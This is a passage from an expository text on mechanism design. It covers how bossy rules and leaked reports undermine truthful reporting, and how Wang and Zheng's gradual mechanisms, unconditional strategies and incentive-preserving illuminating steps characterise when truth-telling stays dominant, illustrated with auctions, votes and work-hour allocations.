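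Such reactions are possible because the second-price rule is *bossy*, meaning that a person can change her report in a way that affects someone else's welfare but not her own. For example, a bidder who will lose anyway can change what the winner pays.

The first bidder's best bid depends on how the second bidder uses this power. In *Auctions with Leaks About Early Bids*, Fischer, Güth and colleagues compare three replies by a second bidder who sees a bid above her value. She can bid honestly, bid just below the first bid out of spite, or bid 0 to help the winner. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both bidders care only about their average gain, and the second bidder sees the first bid with probability 1/2. A first bidder with a value of 0.4 should then bid 0.4 if she expects honesty, about 0.27 if she expects spite, and 0.8 if she expects help.

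Fischer and colleagues also ran the auction with students in Germany. In the second-price sessions, 97% of the bids by people who had seen the first bid were optimal, meaning they won when winning was profitable and lost when it was not. Almost everyone was therefore acting in their own interest, but that did not determine how much the winner would pay. Among those who could not profitably win, 61.1% of bids fitted the honest, spiteful or helpful pattern. Some of these matches are probably accidental, since 42.6% of comparable bids also fitted them in the first-price auctions, where a losing bid affects nobody's payoff.

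### A strict reason to lie

Under a rule that is not bossy, if Nora's reaction makes no difference to her, it makes no difference to Felix either. Schummer and Velez note that choosing such a rule solves the problem when everyone knows everyone else's preferences. They also give an example in which it fails to do so because people have private information.

In a version of their example, a manager divides four hours of work among Felix, Nora, Ines and their colleague Omar. Each has an ideal number of hours and dislikes getting more or less than that. The manager uses the *uniform rule*, which is strategy-proof and not bossy. If the ideals add up to more than four hours, everyone gets the same number of hours, except that anyone who wants less than that gets their ideal. If the ideals add up to less than four hours, everyone gets the same number of hours, except that anyone who wants more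 than that gets their ideal.

Nora's ideal is 1 or 2 hours, with equal probability. The ideals of Felix, Ines and Omar, in that order, are (2, 2, 2), (2.5, 0, 0) or (3, 0, 0), also with equal probability and independently of Nora's. All four report aloud in the order Felix, Nora, Ines, Omar.

Schummer and Velez construct an equilibrium in which everyone is honest, with two exceptions. Felix reports 2.5 when his ideal is 3, and Nora reports 2 whenever she hears him report 3. The table shows what Felix gets when his ideal is 3.

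| Felix's report | Nora's ideal | Nora's report | Felix's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 (honest) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Felix does strictly better on average by lying. The outcome is also wasteful, because if Nora's ideal is 1, honest reports from everyone would give all four exactly what they want.

Nora exaggerates because of what she infers from Felix's report. Nobody is supposed to report 3 in this equilibrium, so if Felix does, she has to guess his ideal. She concludes that it is 2, which would mean that Ines and Omar also want 2 hours each. There would then be less work than people want, and she would get 1 hour whether she reported 1 or 2, so she thinks exaggerating is harmless. But if Felix was telling the truth, Ines and Omar want no work, and her exaggeration leaves both her and Felix an hour away from their ideals.

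Nora's inference is mistaken in that case, but not arbitrary. If Felix's ideal is 2, he loses nothing by reporting 3, because he gets 1 hour whether he reports 2 or 3. If his ideal were 2.5 or 3, he would lose by doing so. Schummer and Velez also show that the equilibrium passes standard tests designed to exclude far-fetched beliefs.

The example shows that behaving this way can be rational, but it doesn't show that people will do so. Nora believes reporting 1 and reporting 2 are equally good for her, so she could just as well be honest. The same mechanism also has an equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth.

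### When every equilibrium gives the honest result

The example depends on a close link between the preferences of Felix, Ines and Omar. If Felix wants 3 hours, Ines cannot want 2. Schummer and Velez rule out such links with a condition they call *Cartesian support*, which requires that no group's private information excludes a preference that someone outside the group might have. Preferences may still be correlated, as long as every combination remains possible.

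If the condition holds, the rule is strategy-proof and not bossy, and people report in a known order, every equilibrium of the kind studied leaves everyone as well off as if all had been honest. Honesty is also a best reply in each of these equilibria. Under the condition, Nora can no longer be certain, after a surprising report, that the people still to come will make her report irrelevant. With only two people, the result holds without the condition, because the second person has no later reports to guess about.

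If the order is random and reports are anonymous, independent preferences are not enough. Schummer and Velez give a second example in which people wrongly attribute a high report to the one colleague who usually wants nothing, and so expect no low reports later. To exclude this, they require that everyone has the same set of possible preferences and that swapping the other people's reports never affects a person's welfare.

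Their conditions are plausible among strangers, but they can fail if, for example, Nora knows that Felix and Ines are siblings with identical tastes. The conditions also don't make honesty dominant. The public vote between x and y satisfies them if each voter might prefer either option, whatever the others prefer. Every equilibrium then elects the option that most voters prefer, but Nora's honest vote still backfires if Felix and Ines both vote against her.

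## What is an unconditional strategy, and what does it simplify?

In the open auction, where Nora hears Felix's bid before making her own, she has 27 plans. To check that her honest plan is dominant, we need to compare it with only two of the other 26. In a large class of mechanisms with stages, a person can check whether lying could benefit her by considering only the plans in which she pretends to be one particular type from beginning to end. Wang and Zheng call these plans *unconditional strategies* and the mechanisms *gradual mechanisms*.

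### Reporting a type piece by piece

Wang and Zheng describe a gradual mechanism as an exchange of letters with an administrator. At each stage, he sends one or more participants a form and a private message. The form lists categories of types, and the participant ticks the category that contains her type. In the message, he may tell her something about what the others have ticked. If she gets another form later, it subdivides the category she ticked last. The administrator continues until he knows enough to settle the outcome.

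More formally, a gradual mechanism for a rule f meets three conditions:

1. Every action is a non-empty set of the person's own possible types.
2. The sets she can choose from do not overlap, and together they make up exactly the set she reported last. At her first move, they make up all her possible types.
3. When play ends, the outcome is f(θ) for every list of types θ that is still possible, given everyone's last report.

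The direct mechanism is a gradual mechanism with a single form on which every category contains one type. A rising-price auction also fits the definition if values are whole numbers. A bidder who stays at a price of 6 reports the set of values above 6, and one who leaves at 6 reports the value 6.

Because each report has to narrow the previous one, people cannot contradict themselves. If Nora has said that painting a is her favourite of three, the organiser may not later let her choose b over a. The same condition guarantees that someone who has been honest so far always finds exactly one category that contains her type.

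Under the condition on outcomes, the administrator may stop before learning a person's full type only if the missing part could not change the outcome.

### A vote between L, M and R

Wang and Zheng's running example is an election with two voters and three candidates, L, M and R. A voter of type L prefers L to M and M to R. A voter of type R has the opposite ranking. A voter of type M likes M best and is indifferent between the other two. The rule elects L or R if both voters agree on that candidate, and M otherwise.

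| | Felix is L | Felix is M | Felix is R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora is L | L | M | M |
| Nora is M | M | M | M |
| Nora is R | M | M | R |

This is related to the median rule for room temperatures. If we order the candidates L, M, R and add a fixed vote for M to the two real votes, the candidate with the median vote wins.

The rule is strategy-proof. Suppose Nora is of type L. If Felix reports L, an honest report from her elects L instead of M. If he reports M, her report makes no difference. If he reports R, an honest report elects M, and she could change that only by reporting R, which would elect her least favourite candidate. The argument for type R is the same with L and R exchanged, and a voter of type M can always elect her favourite by reporting it.

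The following gradual mechanism, a variation on one of Wang and Zheng's, carries out the rule in up to three steps:

1. Nora reports {M} or {L, R}. If she reports {M}, candidate M wins and the vote is over.
2. Otherwise, Felix reports {L}, {M} or {R}. If he reports {M}, candidate M wins and the vote is over.
3. Otherwise, the administrator tells Nora what Felix reported, and she reports {L} or {R}.

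If Nora reports {L, R} and Felix reports {M}, the administrator never learns which of the two types she is. He doesn't need to, because M wins in either case. But if Felix reports {L}, the administrator has to ask Nora, since L wins if she is of type L and M wins if she is of type R.

### One type from beginning to end

A strategy is unconditional for a type if, at every point where that type is still possible, it picks the set containing that type. For example, the unconditional strategy for type L in this vote is to report {L, R} at the start and {L} at the end, whatever Felix has said.

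Nora has three information sets: the start, the point after Felix reports {L}, and the point after he reports {R}. With two options at each, she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies.

| Nora's first report | After Felix reports {L} | After Felix reports {R} | Unconditional for |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L, R} | {L} | {L} | type L |
| {L, R} | {R} | {R} | type R |
| {M} | {L} or {R} | {L} or {R} | type M (four strategies) |
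| {L, R} | {L} | {R} | no type |
| {L, R} | {R} | {L} | no type |

Nora's report depends on Felix's only in the last two strategies. She copies his report in one and reports the opposite in the other.

Every type in every gradual mechanism has an unconditional strategy. We can construct one by choosing the set that contains the type wherever such a set exists, and any set elsewhere. Exactly one set contains the type as long as the person's own earlier reports have not excluded it.

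A type may have several unconditional strategies, as type M does here, but they differ only at points that the player's own earlier reports have made unreachable. Once Nora has reported {M}, the vote is over, so what she would have reported later makes no difference. All of a type's unconditional strategies therefore produce the same course of play against any given strategies of the other players.

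Telling the truth means following an unconditional strategy for one's real type. Wang and Zheng call a gradual mechanism *incentive compatible* if telling the truth is a dominant strategy for every type of every person.

This definition places no demands on someone who has already lied. If Nora is of type M but reports {L, R}, neither of her later options is honest. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, define truth-telling in a similar class of mechanisms and also leave it open what a person does after excluding her own type. (In the menu mechanisms of Mackenzie and Zhou (2022), people choose from menus of possible assignments, so they can return to honesty after a lie.)

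### Why pretending to be one type is enough

Suppose Nora has a strategy that reacts to everything she hears. For any given strategies of the others, she could achieve the same result by pretending to be one type throughout.

To prove this for any person i, fix the others' strategies s₋ᵢ and let i use any strategy sᵢ.

1. Play ends at some point z. Choose any type θᵢ from the last set that person i reported on the way there.
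2. Each of her reports was part of the one before, so all her reports on the way to z contain θᵢ.
3. The sets on offer at each of her moves did not overlap. The set she chose was therefore the only one that contained θᵢ, and the unconditional strategy for θᵢ picks it too.
4. The others' strategies have not changed, so they make the same moves as before for as long as she does. If she switches to the unconditional strategy for θᵢ, play again ends at z.

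The two strategies therefore lead to the same outcome against s₋ᵢ, so if sᵢ does better than honesty there, consistently pretending to be θᵢ does too. This means a gradual mechanism is incentive compatible if and only if honesty is at least as good as consistently pretending to be any other type, whatever strategies the others use. Wang and Zheng proved this as a separate proposition in the first version of their paper, in January 2025. In the current version, from June 2026, they derive it from a lemma about which strategies can lead to a given point in the game.

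Nora's strategy of copying Felix is not unconditional for any type, but it always gives the same result as pretending to be some type, though which type may depend on what Felix does. If he reports {L}, copying him is equivalent to pretending to be L. If he reports {R}, it is equivalent to pretending to be R, and if he reports {M}, it is equivalent to either one. Copying him can therefore do better than honesty only if one of these pretences does.

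In the open auction, we need to compare Nora's honest plan, "always bid 10", with only two alternatives, "always bid 7" and "always bid 13". Felix has three possible bids, so we make 2 × 3 = 6 comparisons instead of 26 × 3 = 78. In the version with bids from 1 to 10, we need to consider only nine of Nora's ten billion plans as alternatives to honesty.

### Why the others keep all their plans

If we could simplify the other players' strategies in the same way, we would have fewer plans to check. When asking whether Felix should be honest, for example, we would consider only the 3 of Nora's 27 plans in which she always behaves like one of her types.

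We cannot, because the argument above follows a single course of play. To test whether Felix does best by telling the truth, we need to compare the course of play in which he tells the truth with the one in which he lies, and Nora's plan may match a different type in each.

Her plan to bid 7 if Felix bids 8, and 13 otherwise, is an example. If the painting is worth 12 to Felix, she behaves like someone who values it at 13 when he bids honestly, and like someone who values it at 7 when he bids 8. The table shows what happens if we replace her plan with the plan of a single type.

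| Nora's plan | Felix's gain if he bids 12 | Felix's gain if he bids 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 after a bid of 8, otherwise 13 | 0 | 5 |
| always 7 | 5 | 5 |
| always 10 | 2 | 0 |
| always 13 | 0 | 0 |

Felix has a reason to lie only in the first row. If we looked only at the plans of single types, we would conclude that his honest bid is dominant. We would also conclude that honesty is dominant in every gradual mechanism for every strategy-proof rule, because we would only be checking strategy-proofness again.

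Wang and Zheng give a general way to construct such two-faced plans by joining the strategies of two types. The player reports like one type from a given information set onwards and like the other type everywhere else. This can make a difference only if she learns something before the two types have to report differently. If Felix's bid stays sealed, Nora cannot bid like one type when he bids 12 and like another when he bids 8.

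### A test that compares outcomes of the rule

The reduction leads to a test in which person i's strategies no longer appear. A list of types θ is *consistent* with the others' strategies s₋ᵢ if person i has some strategy that, together with s₋ᵢ, leads to an end point where every type in θ is still possible.

For example, Nora's plan to bid 7 if Felix bids 8, and 13 otherwise, is consistent with the list "Felix 12, Nora 13", because Felix can bid 12 and she would then bid 13. It is also consistent with "Felix 8, Nora 7", but not with "Felix 12, Nora 7".

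Wang and Zheng show that a gradual mechanism for f is incentive compatible if and only if, for every person i,

f(θ¹) is at least as good for type θᵢ¹ as f(θ²), whenever θ¹ and θ² are consistent with the same strategies s₋ᵢ.

Here θᵢ¹ is person i's type in the list θ¹. We can think of θ¹ as the list the administrator might infer if person i is honest, and θ² as the list he might infer if she lies.

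For the first of the proof's two directions, suppose that the rule passes the test. Take any type θᵢ, any lie and any strategies s₋ᵢ. If person i is honest, play ends at a point where her true type is still possible, so we can choose a list θ¹ from that end point that contains it. If she lies, we choose any list θ² from the end point that play reaches. Both lists are consistent with s₋ᵢ, and the outcomes are f(θ¹) and f(θ²). Because the rule passes the test, she does not prefer f(θ²) to f(θ¹).

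Suppose instead that the mechanism is incentive compatible, and that θ¹ and θ² are both consistent with s₋ᵢ. By the argument for the reduction, the unconditional strategy for θᵢ¹ leads to f(θ¹), and the one for θᵢ² leads to f(θ²). If her true type is θᵢ¹, the first strategy is honest and therefore dominant, so f(θ¹) is at least as good for her as f(θ²).

Whether a mechanism passes depends on which pairs of lists the others can produce with a single plan. In the sealed auction, Nora's value has to be the same in both lists. Felix has three possible values and two possible lies for each, and Nora has three possible bids, so there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 comparisons. In all of them, honesty does at least as well as lying, because the second-price rule is strategy-proof.

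In the open auction, Nora can behave like one type after an honest bid and like any other after a lie. That triples the number of comparisons to 54, and four of them fail.

| Felix's value | Nora's bid if he is honest | Felix's false bid | Nora's bid if he lies | Gain from honesty | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 13 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
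| 12 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 5 |

Each row specifies Nora's responses to bids of 8 and 12 but not to a bid of 5. She has three possible responses to a bid of 5, so each row stands for three plans. Together, the rows cover the 12 plans that give Felix a reason to lie.

### What strategy-proofness guarantees

The revelation argument implies that a gradual mechanism can be incentive compatible only if its rule is strategy-proof. The test implies this too. If everyone except person i follows the unconditional strategies for the types θ₋ᵢ, then both (θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) and (θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) are consistent with those strategies. For these two lists of types, the test is the formula for strategy-proofness.

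Strategy-proofness is also sufficient if nobody learns anything about the others before reporting. Each of the others then ends up reporting the same set whatever person i does. Suppose θ¹ and θ² are both consistent with the others' strategies. The others' types may differ between θ¹ and θ², but they come from the same final sets, so replacing θ₋ᵢ² with θ₋ᵢ¹ does not change the outcome. Therefore f(θ²) equals f(θᵢ², θ₋ᵢ¹), and strategy-proofness implies that type θᵢ¹ finds f(θ¹) at least as good as f(θ²).

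Keeping reports secret is not enough to meet the condition "nobody learns anything." Suppose the administrator of the three-step vote kept Felix's report to himself. When Nora received her second form, she would still know that Felix had not reported {M}, because otherwise the vote would already be over. To remove this information, the administrator would always have to send her the form, even when her answer could no longer affect the result.

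In this vote, however, the information does no harm, and even Nora's plan to oppose Felix gives him no reason to lie. Whatever the other voter does, someone who reports L gets L or M, someone who reports M gets M, and someone who reports R gets M or R. A voter of type L therefore gets M or better by being honest and M or worse by lying. The same holds for type R, and a voter of type M is certain to get her favourite by being honest. So every pair of lists passes the test, and every gradual mechanism for this rule is incentive compatible, no matter who hears what.

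### From other mechanisms to gradual ones

Many mechanisms do not ask people for sets of types. In the choice of paintings, Nora takes one, and then Felix takes one of the other two. But we can translate these moves into reports about types. Nora's move "take a" corresponds to two of the six possible rankings, abc and acb, which put a first. If a is gone, Felix's move "take b" corresponds to the three rankings that put b above c, which are abc, bac and bca.

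The same translation works for any mechanism that carries out a rule in dominant strategies. It takes two steps:

1. Fix a dominant strategy for every type and remove all histories that no list of types reaches when everyone follows these strategies. This is *pruning*, which Häfner and colleagues define for any set of candidate strategies, whether or not they form an equilibrium.
2. Rename each remaining action as the set of types that choose it. If only one action remains at some point, drop the decision.

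The result satisfies the definition of a gradual mechanism. Each type chooses one action at each turn, so the sets of types do not overlap, and together they contain all the types that have made the same choices so far. Any list of types still possible at the end would have led there in the original mechanism, so the outcome is the one the rule assigns to that list.

Honesty is also dominant in the pruned mechanism. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proves that pruning preserves obvious dominance, a stronger property, and the same argument works for ordinary dominance. We can extend any strategy in the pruned mechanism to the original one by choosing arbitrary actions at the removed histories. If everyone uses such extended strategies, play never reaches those histories, so the outcome is the same. If a lie did better than honesty in the pruned mechanism, it would therefore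 also do better than the dominant strategy in the original.

Wang and Zheng conclude that a designer who wants dominant strategies and the usual benefits of stages can restrict attention to gradual mechanisms. They argue that those benefits usually come from the information people reveal by following their equilibrium strategies, which pruning preserves. In the first version of the paper, they also suggest that a designer could first settle the paths people follow in equilibrium and then consider whether adding unused paths would help.

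Unused paths can be useful. In Mizukami and Wakayama's two-trader example, a third move that the first trader would never choose kept the second trader's harmful lie from being dominant. Pruning removes that move, so the lie becomes dominant again, alongside honesty.

Pruning can also hide problems caused by unused paths. Suppose Felix may burn Nora's painting after both have chosen. He cares only about his own painting, so never burning hers is a dominant strategy for him. If we prune the mechanism on the assumption that he follows it and both choose their favourites, we get the ordinary choice of paintings, in which honesty is dominant. But in the original mechanism, Felix might plan to burn Nora's painting only if she takes a. If a is her favourite, she would then do better to take b. Nora therefore has no dominant strategy in the original mechanism, so the translation never applied to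 it. An organiser checking an existing procedure has to include the moves he expects nobody to make.

### Why the definition leaves information open

In Bade and Gonczarowski's earlier *gradual revelation mechanisms*, people also report ever smaller sets of types. But everyone sees every previous report, nobody moves twice in a row, and a person reveals her full type as soon as she can settle everything about the outcome that matters to her.

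They can impose these requirements because they study obvious dominance. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best result of any deviation, counting from the point where the two diverge. Bade and Gonczarowski prove that a rule has a mechanism with obviously dominant strategies if and only if it has a gradual revelation mechanism in which truth-telling is obviously dominant. Their proof starts by splitting every information set into single histories, so that everyone sees everything. This keeps the strategies obviously dominant, because comparing the worst result with the best already allows for any reaction by the others. Mackenzie, in *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation*, proves a similar result for rules that involve chance. In his version, the administrator draws a game form at random, and people then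 take turns making public announcements about their private information.

For ordinary dominance, the same step can destroy the property it is meant to preserve, as it does when the auctioneer reads Felix's sealed bid aloud to Nora. Wang and Zheng's definition therefore lets the organiser decide who hears what.

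## Which changes to a mechanism can destroy dominance?

An organiser can turn any gradual mechanism into the direct mechanism for the same rule through a series of small changes. Wang and Zheng need only three kinds of change, and two of them never affect whether honesty is dominant. The third changes what a participant knows about the others when she reports. So if honesty is dominant in the direct mechanism but not in a gradual one, some piece of information about the others must be responsible, and we can find out which.

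### Splitting, coalescing and illuminating

*Splitting* adds a question at the end. Suppose the vote between L, M and R is over, and Felix's last report was {L, R}. The administrator then asks him which of the two types he is, and nobody else learns the answer. His answer cannot change the winner, because a gradual mechanism ends only when all the types still possible lead to the same outcome.

*Coalescing* merges two questions into one. Suppose Nora reports {M} or {L, R}, and after {L, R} she always gets a second form with the options {L} and {R}. If she learns nothing about Felix between the two forms, the administrator can put {L}, {M} and {R} on the first form. The administrator must not tell Felix more than before, so if Felix used to hear only whether Nora had reported {M}, he still hears only that.

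The recipient must also learn nothing from the arrival of the second form. In the three-step vote described earlier, Nora gets a second form only if Felix has not reported {M}, so the administrator cannot merge her two forms until he has made some other changes.

*Illuminating* divides an information set in two. For example, the auctioneer might tell Nora whether Felix's sealed bid was more than 10. The possible moves and their outcomes stay the same. If Nora had to move again, this information would divide her later information sets too, because she would remember it.

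All three changes also work in reverse. The reverse of illuminating is to withhold something that a person used to learn.

### Why splitting and coalescing are harmless

When the administrator adds a final question for Felix, each of his old strategies becomes two that differ only in the answer to that question. Both lead to the same outcome as the old strategy, whatever Nora does, and her strategies do not change. Honesty is therefore dominant after the change if and only if it was dominant before.

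With two forms, Nora has four strategies, but "{M}, then {L}" and "{M}, then {R}" always lead to the same result, so she has only three distinct plans. The merged form gives her one strategy for each plan. Felix cannot tell the two versions apart, and the outcomes are the same.

These two changes come from an older literature on when two games with stages count as the same game. The *reduced normal form* of a game is a table of the results of every combination of strategies, with strategies that always give the same results listed only once. Thompson's 1952 RAND Corporation paper, *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, describes four transformations. Two finite games have the same reduced normal form if and only if these transformations can turn one into the other.

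The four transformations are coalescing moves, adding a superfluous move (splitting is a special case), changing the order of two moves when neither player sees what the other does, and inflation and deflation. Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argued that inflation and deflation alters the strategic features of a game. Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019), in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, explain that it can turn a player who remembers everything into one who does not. Elmes and Reny showed that games with perfect recall can do without it if one of the other three transformations is modified.

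*On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Kohlberg and Mertens, 1986) requires that any good solution of a game not depend on differences of this kind. Dominance meets the requirement, since we can check it from the table alone. Illuminating is not one of Thompson's transformations, and it changes the table. In the painting auction, the announcement gives Nora 9 strategies instead of 3.

Two games with the same payoff table may still feel different to the players. Battigalli and colleagues point out that if two people move in turn without seeing each other's choices, only the first has to worry about spies. An organiser who expects leaks may therefore care about the order of moves even where it makes no difference in theory.

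### Why illuminating can do harm

After an illuminating step, each of the informed person's strategies amounts to a pair of old strategies, one to follow if she hears a certain piece of news and one to follow if she doesn't. Nora's 9 strategies after the announcement are the 3 × 3 pairs of bids. Three of these pairs repeat the same bid, so they are her old strategies. In the other six, her bid depends on the news.

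Nora's own incentives do not change. To be honest, she now has to use her honest bid in both halves of the pair. For any given bid by Felix, she hears only one piece of news, so any response she makes gives the same result as one of her old strategies.

Felix's incentives can change. We fix one of Nora's pairs and compare what Felix gets from the truth with what he gets from a particular lie. If both lead to the same news, Nora responds to both with the same old strategy, and Felix is in the same position as before. We need a new check only if the lie changes the news, because Nora can then treat an honest Felix differently from a lying one.

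Wang and Zheng call an illuminating step *incentive-preserving* if it passes this check for everyone except the informed person. In the general notation, suppose the step divides person i's information set hᵢ into hᵢ¹ and hᵢ². Take any other person j and any two lists of types θ¹ and θ² that meet three requirements:

1. Person i's own earlier reports do not rule out either θᵢ¹ or θᵢ² at hᵢ.
2. The other people's types in θ¹ are compatible with what i learns at hᵢ¹, and their types in θ² are compatible with what she learns at hᵢ².
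3. The people other than i and j have some strategies s₋ᵢ,ⱼ that are consistent with both lists.

The step is incentive-preserving if, in all such cases,

f(θ¹) is at least as good for type θⱼ¹ as f(θ²).

Here j's true type is θⱼ¹, and she considers pretending to be θⱼ². The condition must also hold with hᵢ¹ and hᵢ² exchanged. Since θᵢ¹ and θᵢ² can be any types that i has not yet ruled out, the condition must hold even if i responds to the truth in the way that is worst for j and to the lie in the way that is best for j.

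With only two people, the third requirement does not apply, and the condition is easy to check. In the painting auction, suppose the auctioneer tells Nora only whether Felix bid 5. Her possible bids are 7, 10 and 13, so a bid of 5 always loses and Felix gains 0 from it. If the painting is worth 8 or 12 to him, an honest bid never gives him less than 0, so he has no reason to bid 5 instead. If it is worth 5 to him and he wins by bidding 8 or 12, he pays at least 7. This announcement is therefore incentive-preserving.

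Now suppose the auctioneer then tells her whether a bid above 5 was 8 or 12. She can follow plans such as bidding 7 against 8 and 13 against 12, which give Felix a reason to lie. This second announcement destroys dominance in the open auction. All four failed comparisons in the earlier table are between bids of 8 and 12.

### The same news can be safe or harmful

With three or more people, the effect of telling one person something can depend on what the others have already heard. In the public vote between x and y, Nora had a reason to vote dishonestly only because both Felix and Ines could react to her vote. If all three start by voting in secret, telling either Felix or Ines how Nora voted is incentive-preserving, but then telling the other one as well is not.

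The third requirement explains this difference. When only Ines hears about Nora's vote, each of Felix's strategies produces the same vote in both lists, but when Felix hears about it too, the same strategy can have him vote for y in one list and x in another. An organiser therefore cannot approve each announcement as if it were the only one and then make them all.

### The theorem

Wang and Zheng's first theorem concerns a gradual mechanism that implements a strategy-proof rule. The mechanism is incentive compatible if and only if, in a chain of changes that builds it from the direct mechanism, every illuminating step is incentive-preserving.

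Honesty is dominant in the direct mechanism because the rule is strategy-proof. Splitting and coalescing neither create nor destroy dominance. If honesty is dominant before an illuminating step, it stays dominant if and only if the step is incentive-preserving.

Telling people more can destroy dominance but never restore it, so a later step cannot undo a failure caused by an earlier one. A person who learns more keeps all her old strategies. If one of them gave someone else a reason to lie, it still does.

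The theorem also holds whichever chain we choose. If one chain contains a harmful step, honesty is not dominant in the mechanism, so every other chain must contain a harmful step too.

Wang and Zheng also prove that a chain always exists, by taking the mechanism apart:

1. Split until everyone has reported a single type by the time play ends.
2. If someone still has more than one information set, take one of her last ones. If it is the only one she could have reached after her previous report, she has learned nothing since then. The administrator can coalesce the two reports.
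3. If she could also have reached another information set after the same report, compare the options at the two. If they are the same, the administrator can withhold the news that separates them.
4. If the options differ, the other information set must offer some category with several types in it, so another form follows. Go to one of the last information sets after it and repeat the comparison.

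Step 4 cannot go on forever in a finite mechanism, so at some point the administrator can coalesce or withhold. Either change reduces the number of information sets. The process ends with the direct mechanism, in which everyone has only one information set and reports her full type there without knowing anything about the others.

### The chain for the vote between L, M and R

Wang and Zheng illustrate the procedure with another mechanism for the vote between L, M and R. Nora first reports {M} or {L, R}, and Felix hears her report. If she reported {M}, he reports {M} or {L, R}, and the vote ends. If she reported {L, R}, he reports {L}, {M} or {R}, and then she reports {L} or {R} without learning what he reported.

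The administrator can reach the direct mechanism in five steps:

1. Splitting: if Nora reports {M} and Felix reports {L, R}, Felix also has to say which of the two types he is.
2. Coalescing: Felix learns nothing between these two reports, so his form offers {L}, {M} and {R} from the start.
3. Coalescing: Nora learns nothing between her two reports, so she reports {L}, {M} or {R} at once. Felix still hears only whether she reported {M}.
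4. Illuminating in reverse: the administrator stops telling Felix anything about Nora's report.
5. Coalescing: Felix now moves second but knows nothing, so he can report at the start, together with Nora. (Wang and Zheng treat everyone as present at the start, if necessary with a form that has only one option.)

Only step 4 can affect incentives. When it is reversed, Felix learns whether Nora reported {M}. We already know that every gradual mechanism for this rule is incentive compatible, so step 4 must be incentive-preserving.

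The table sets out the comparisons behind this.

| Nora's type | Possible winners if she is honest | False report | Possible winners if she lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L or M | M | M |
| L | L or M | R | M or R |
| M | M | L | L or M |
| M | M | R | M or R |
| R | M or R | L | L or M |
| R | M or R | M | M |

Felix has three possible responses to the truth and three to the lie, so each row covers nine comparisons. The step in the chain involves the four rows in which either Nora's type or her false report is M. In each, Nora's worst result from telling the truth is at least as good for her as her best result from lying.

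Suppose the administrator goes further and tells Felix exactly what Nora reported. This requires a second illuminating step, which separates a report of {L} from a report of {R}. The other two rows cover this step. Honesty does at least as well as lying in both, so it remains dominant even under full disclosure.

### Rules for which no news is safe

At the other extreme, some strategy-proof rules can be implemented by an incentive compatible gradual mechanism only if it is *static*, meaning that everyone reports without learning anything about the others. The 2026 version of Wang and Zheng's paper identifies these rules.

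The condition covers every person i, every pair of her types a and b, and every way to sort the others' possible lists of types into two non-empty groups. We can think of the groups as the two pieces of news that i might hear. In each case, there must be another person j whose lie would change the news, and who would strictly gain from the lie if i reported one of her two types after the lie and the other after the truth. If u is j's true type, v is the false one and θ₋ᵢ,ⱼ is the list of everyone else's types, this means that

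f(a, v, θ₋ᵢ,ⱼ) is strictly better for type u than f(b, u, θ₋ᵢ,ⱼ),

or that the same holds with a and b exchanged. The lists (u, θ₋ᵢ,ⱼ) and (v, θ₋ᵢ,ⱼ) must lie in different groups.

If a rule meets this condition, truth-telling is not a dominant strategy in any non-static mechanism that implements it. In such a mechanism, some participant makes a choice after learning something about the others, so at least two of her types are still possible at that point. She can report like one of these types if play reaches that point and like the other if it does not. Under the condition, this strategy gives another participant a reason to lie.

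If a rule does not meet the condition, there is at least one exception, consisting of a person, two of her types, a and b, and a way to group the others' types. The organiser can build a mechanism around this exception by starting with the direct mechanism but giving this person a form on which a and b are a single category. If she ticks that category, he tells her which group the others' reports fall into and then asks her to choose between a and b. The exception rules out exactly the lies that this information could have made profitable, so truth-telling remains dominant.

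### A small auction with and without room for news

In a second-price auction with two bidders and a fair coin toss for ties, the answer depends on how many values are possible.

Suppose first that the painting is worth either 1 or 2 to each bidder, so Nora can learn only whether Felix bid 1 or 2. Suppose also that it is worth 2 to Felix and that Nora copies his bid. If he truthfully bids 2, they tie at a price of 2, and he gains nothing even if he wins the toss. If he bids 1, they tie at a price of 1, and he gains 1 with probability 1/2. Wang and Zheng use these numbers in a rising-price auction, where Felix does better by leaving at a price of 1 (for an expected gain of 0.5) than by staying in.

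The bidders are symmetric, so the same argument applies to news that Felix receives. The rule therefore meets the condition, and honesty can be dominant only if neither bidder learns anything about the other's bid before bidding.

This result depends on breaking ties by coin toss. If Nora won every tie instead, Felix would never win the painting with a bid of 1, and he would win with a bid of 2 only when Nora bid 1, at a price of 1. Bidding 2 rather than 1 would therefore never leave him worse off if his value was 2, or better off if his value was 1. Truth-telling would then stay dominant if the auctioneer told Nora what Felix had bid, but not if he told Felix what Nora had bid.

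Now suppose the possible values are 1, 2 and 3, and a coin toss again breaks ties. There are three pairs of types for Nora and three ways to sort Felix's values into two groups, which makes nine combinations. Eight of them give Felix a reason to lie. In the exception, Nora commits to a bid of 2 or 3 and is then told whether Felix bid 1.

| Felix's value | His false bid | Worst expected gain from honesty | Best expected gain from lying |
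|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, Felix does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying, even if Nora responds to the truth in the way that is worst for him and to the lie in the way that is best for him. Once she has ruled out a bid of 1 for herself, Felix is certain to lose if he bids 1, so no response from her can reward him for that bid.

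The auctioneer has to ask Nora whether she will bid more than 1 before he tells her whether Felix did. If she could still bid 1 after hearing the news, Felix might bid 1 in the hope that she would do the same. Once she has said yes, the auctioneer can tell her whether Felix also bid more than 1, and then let her choose between 2 and 3.

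## Is there one test for whether truth-telling stays dominant?

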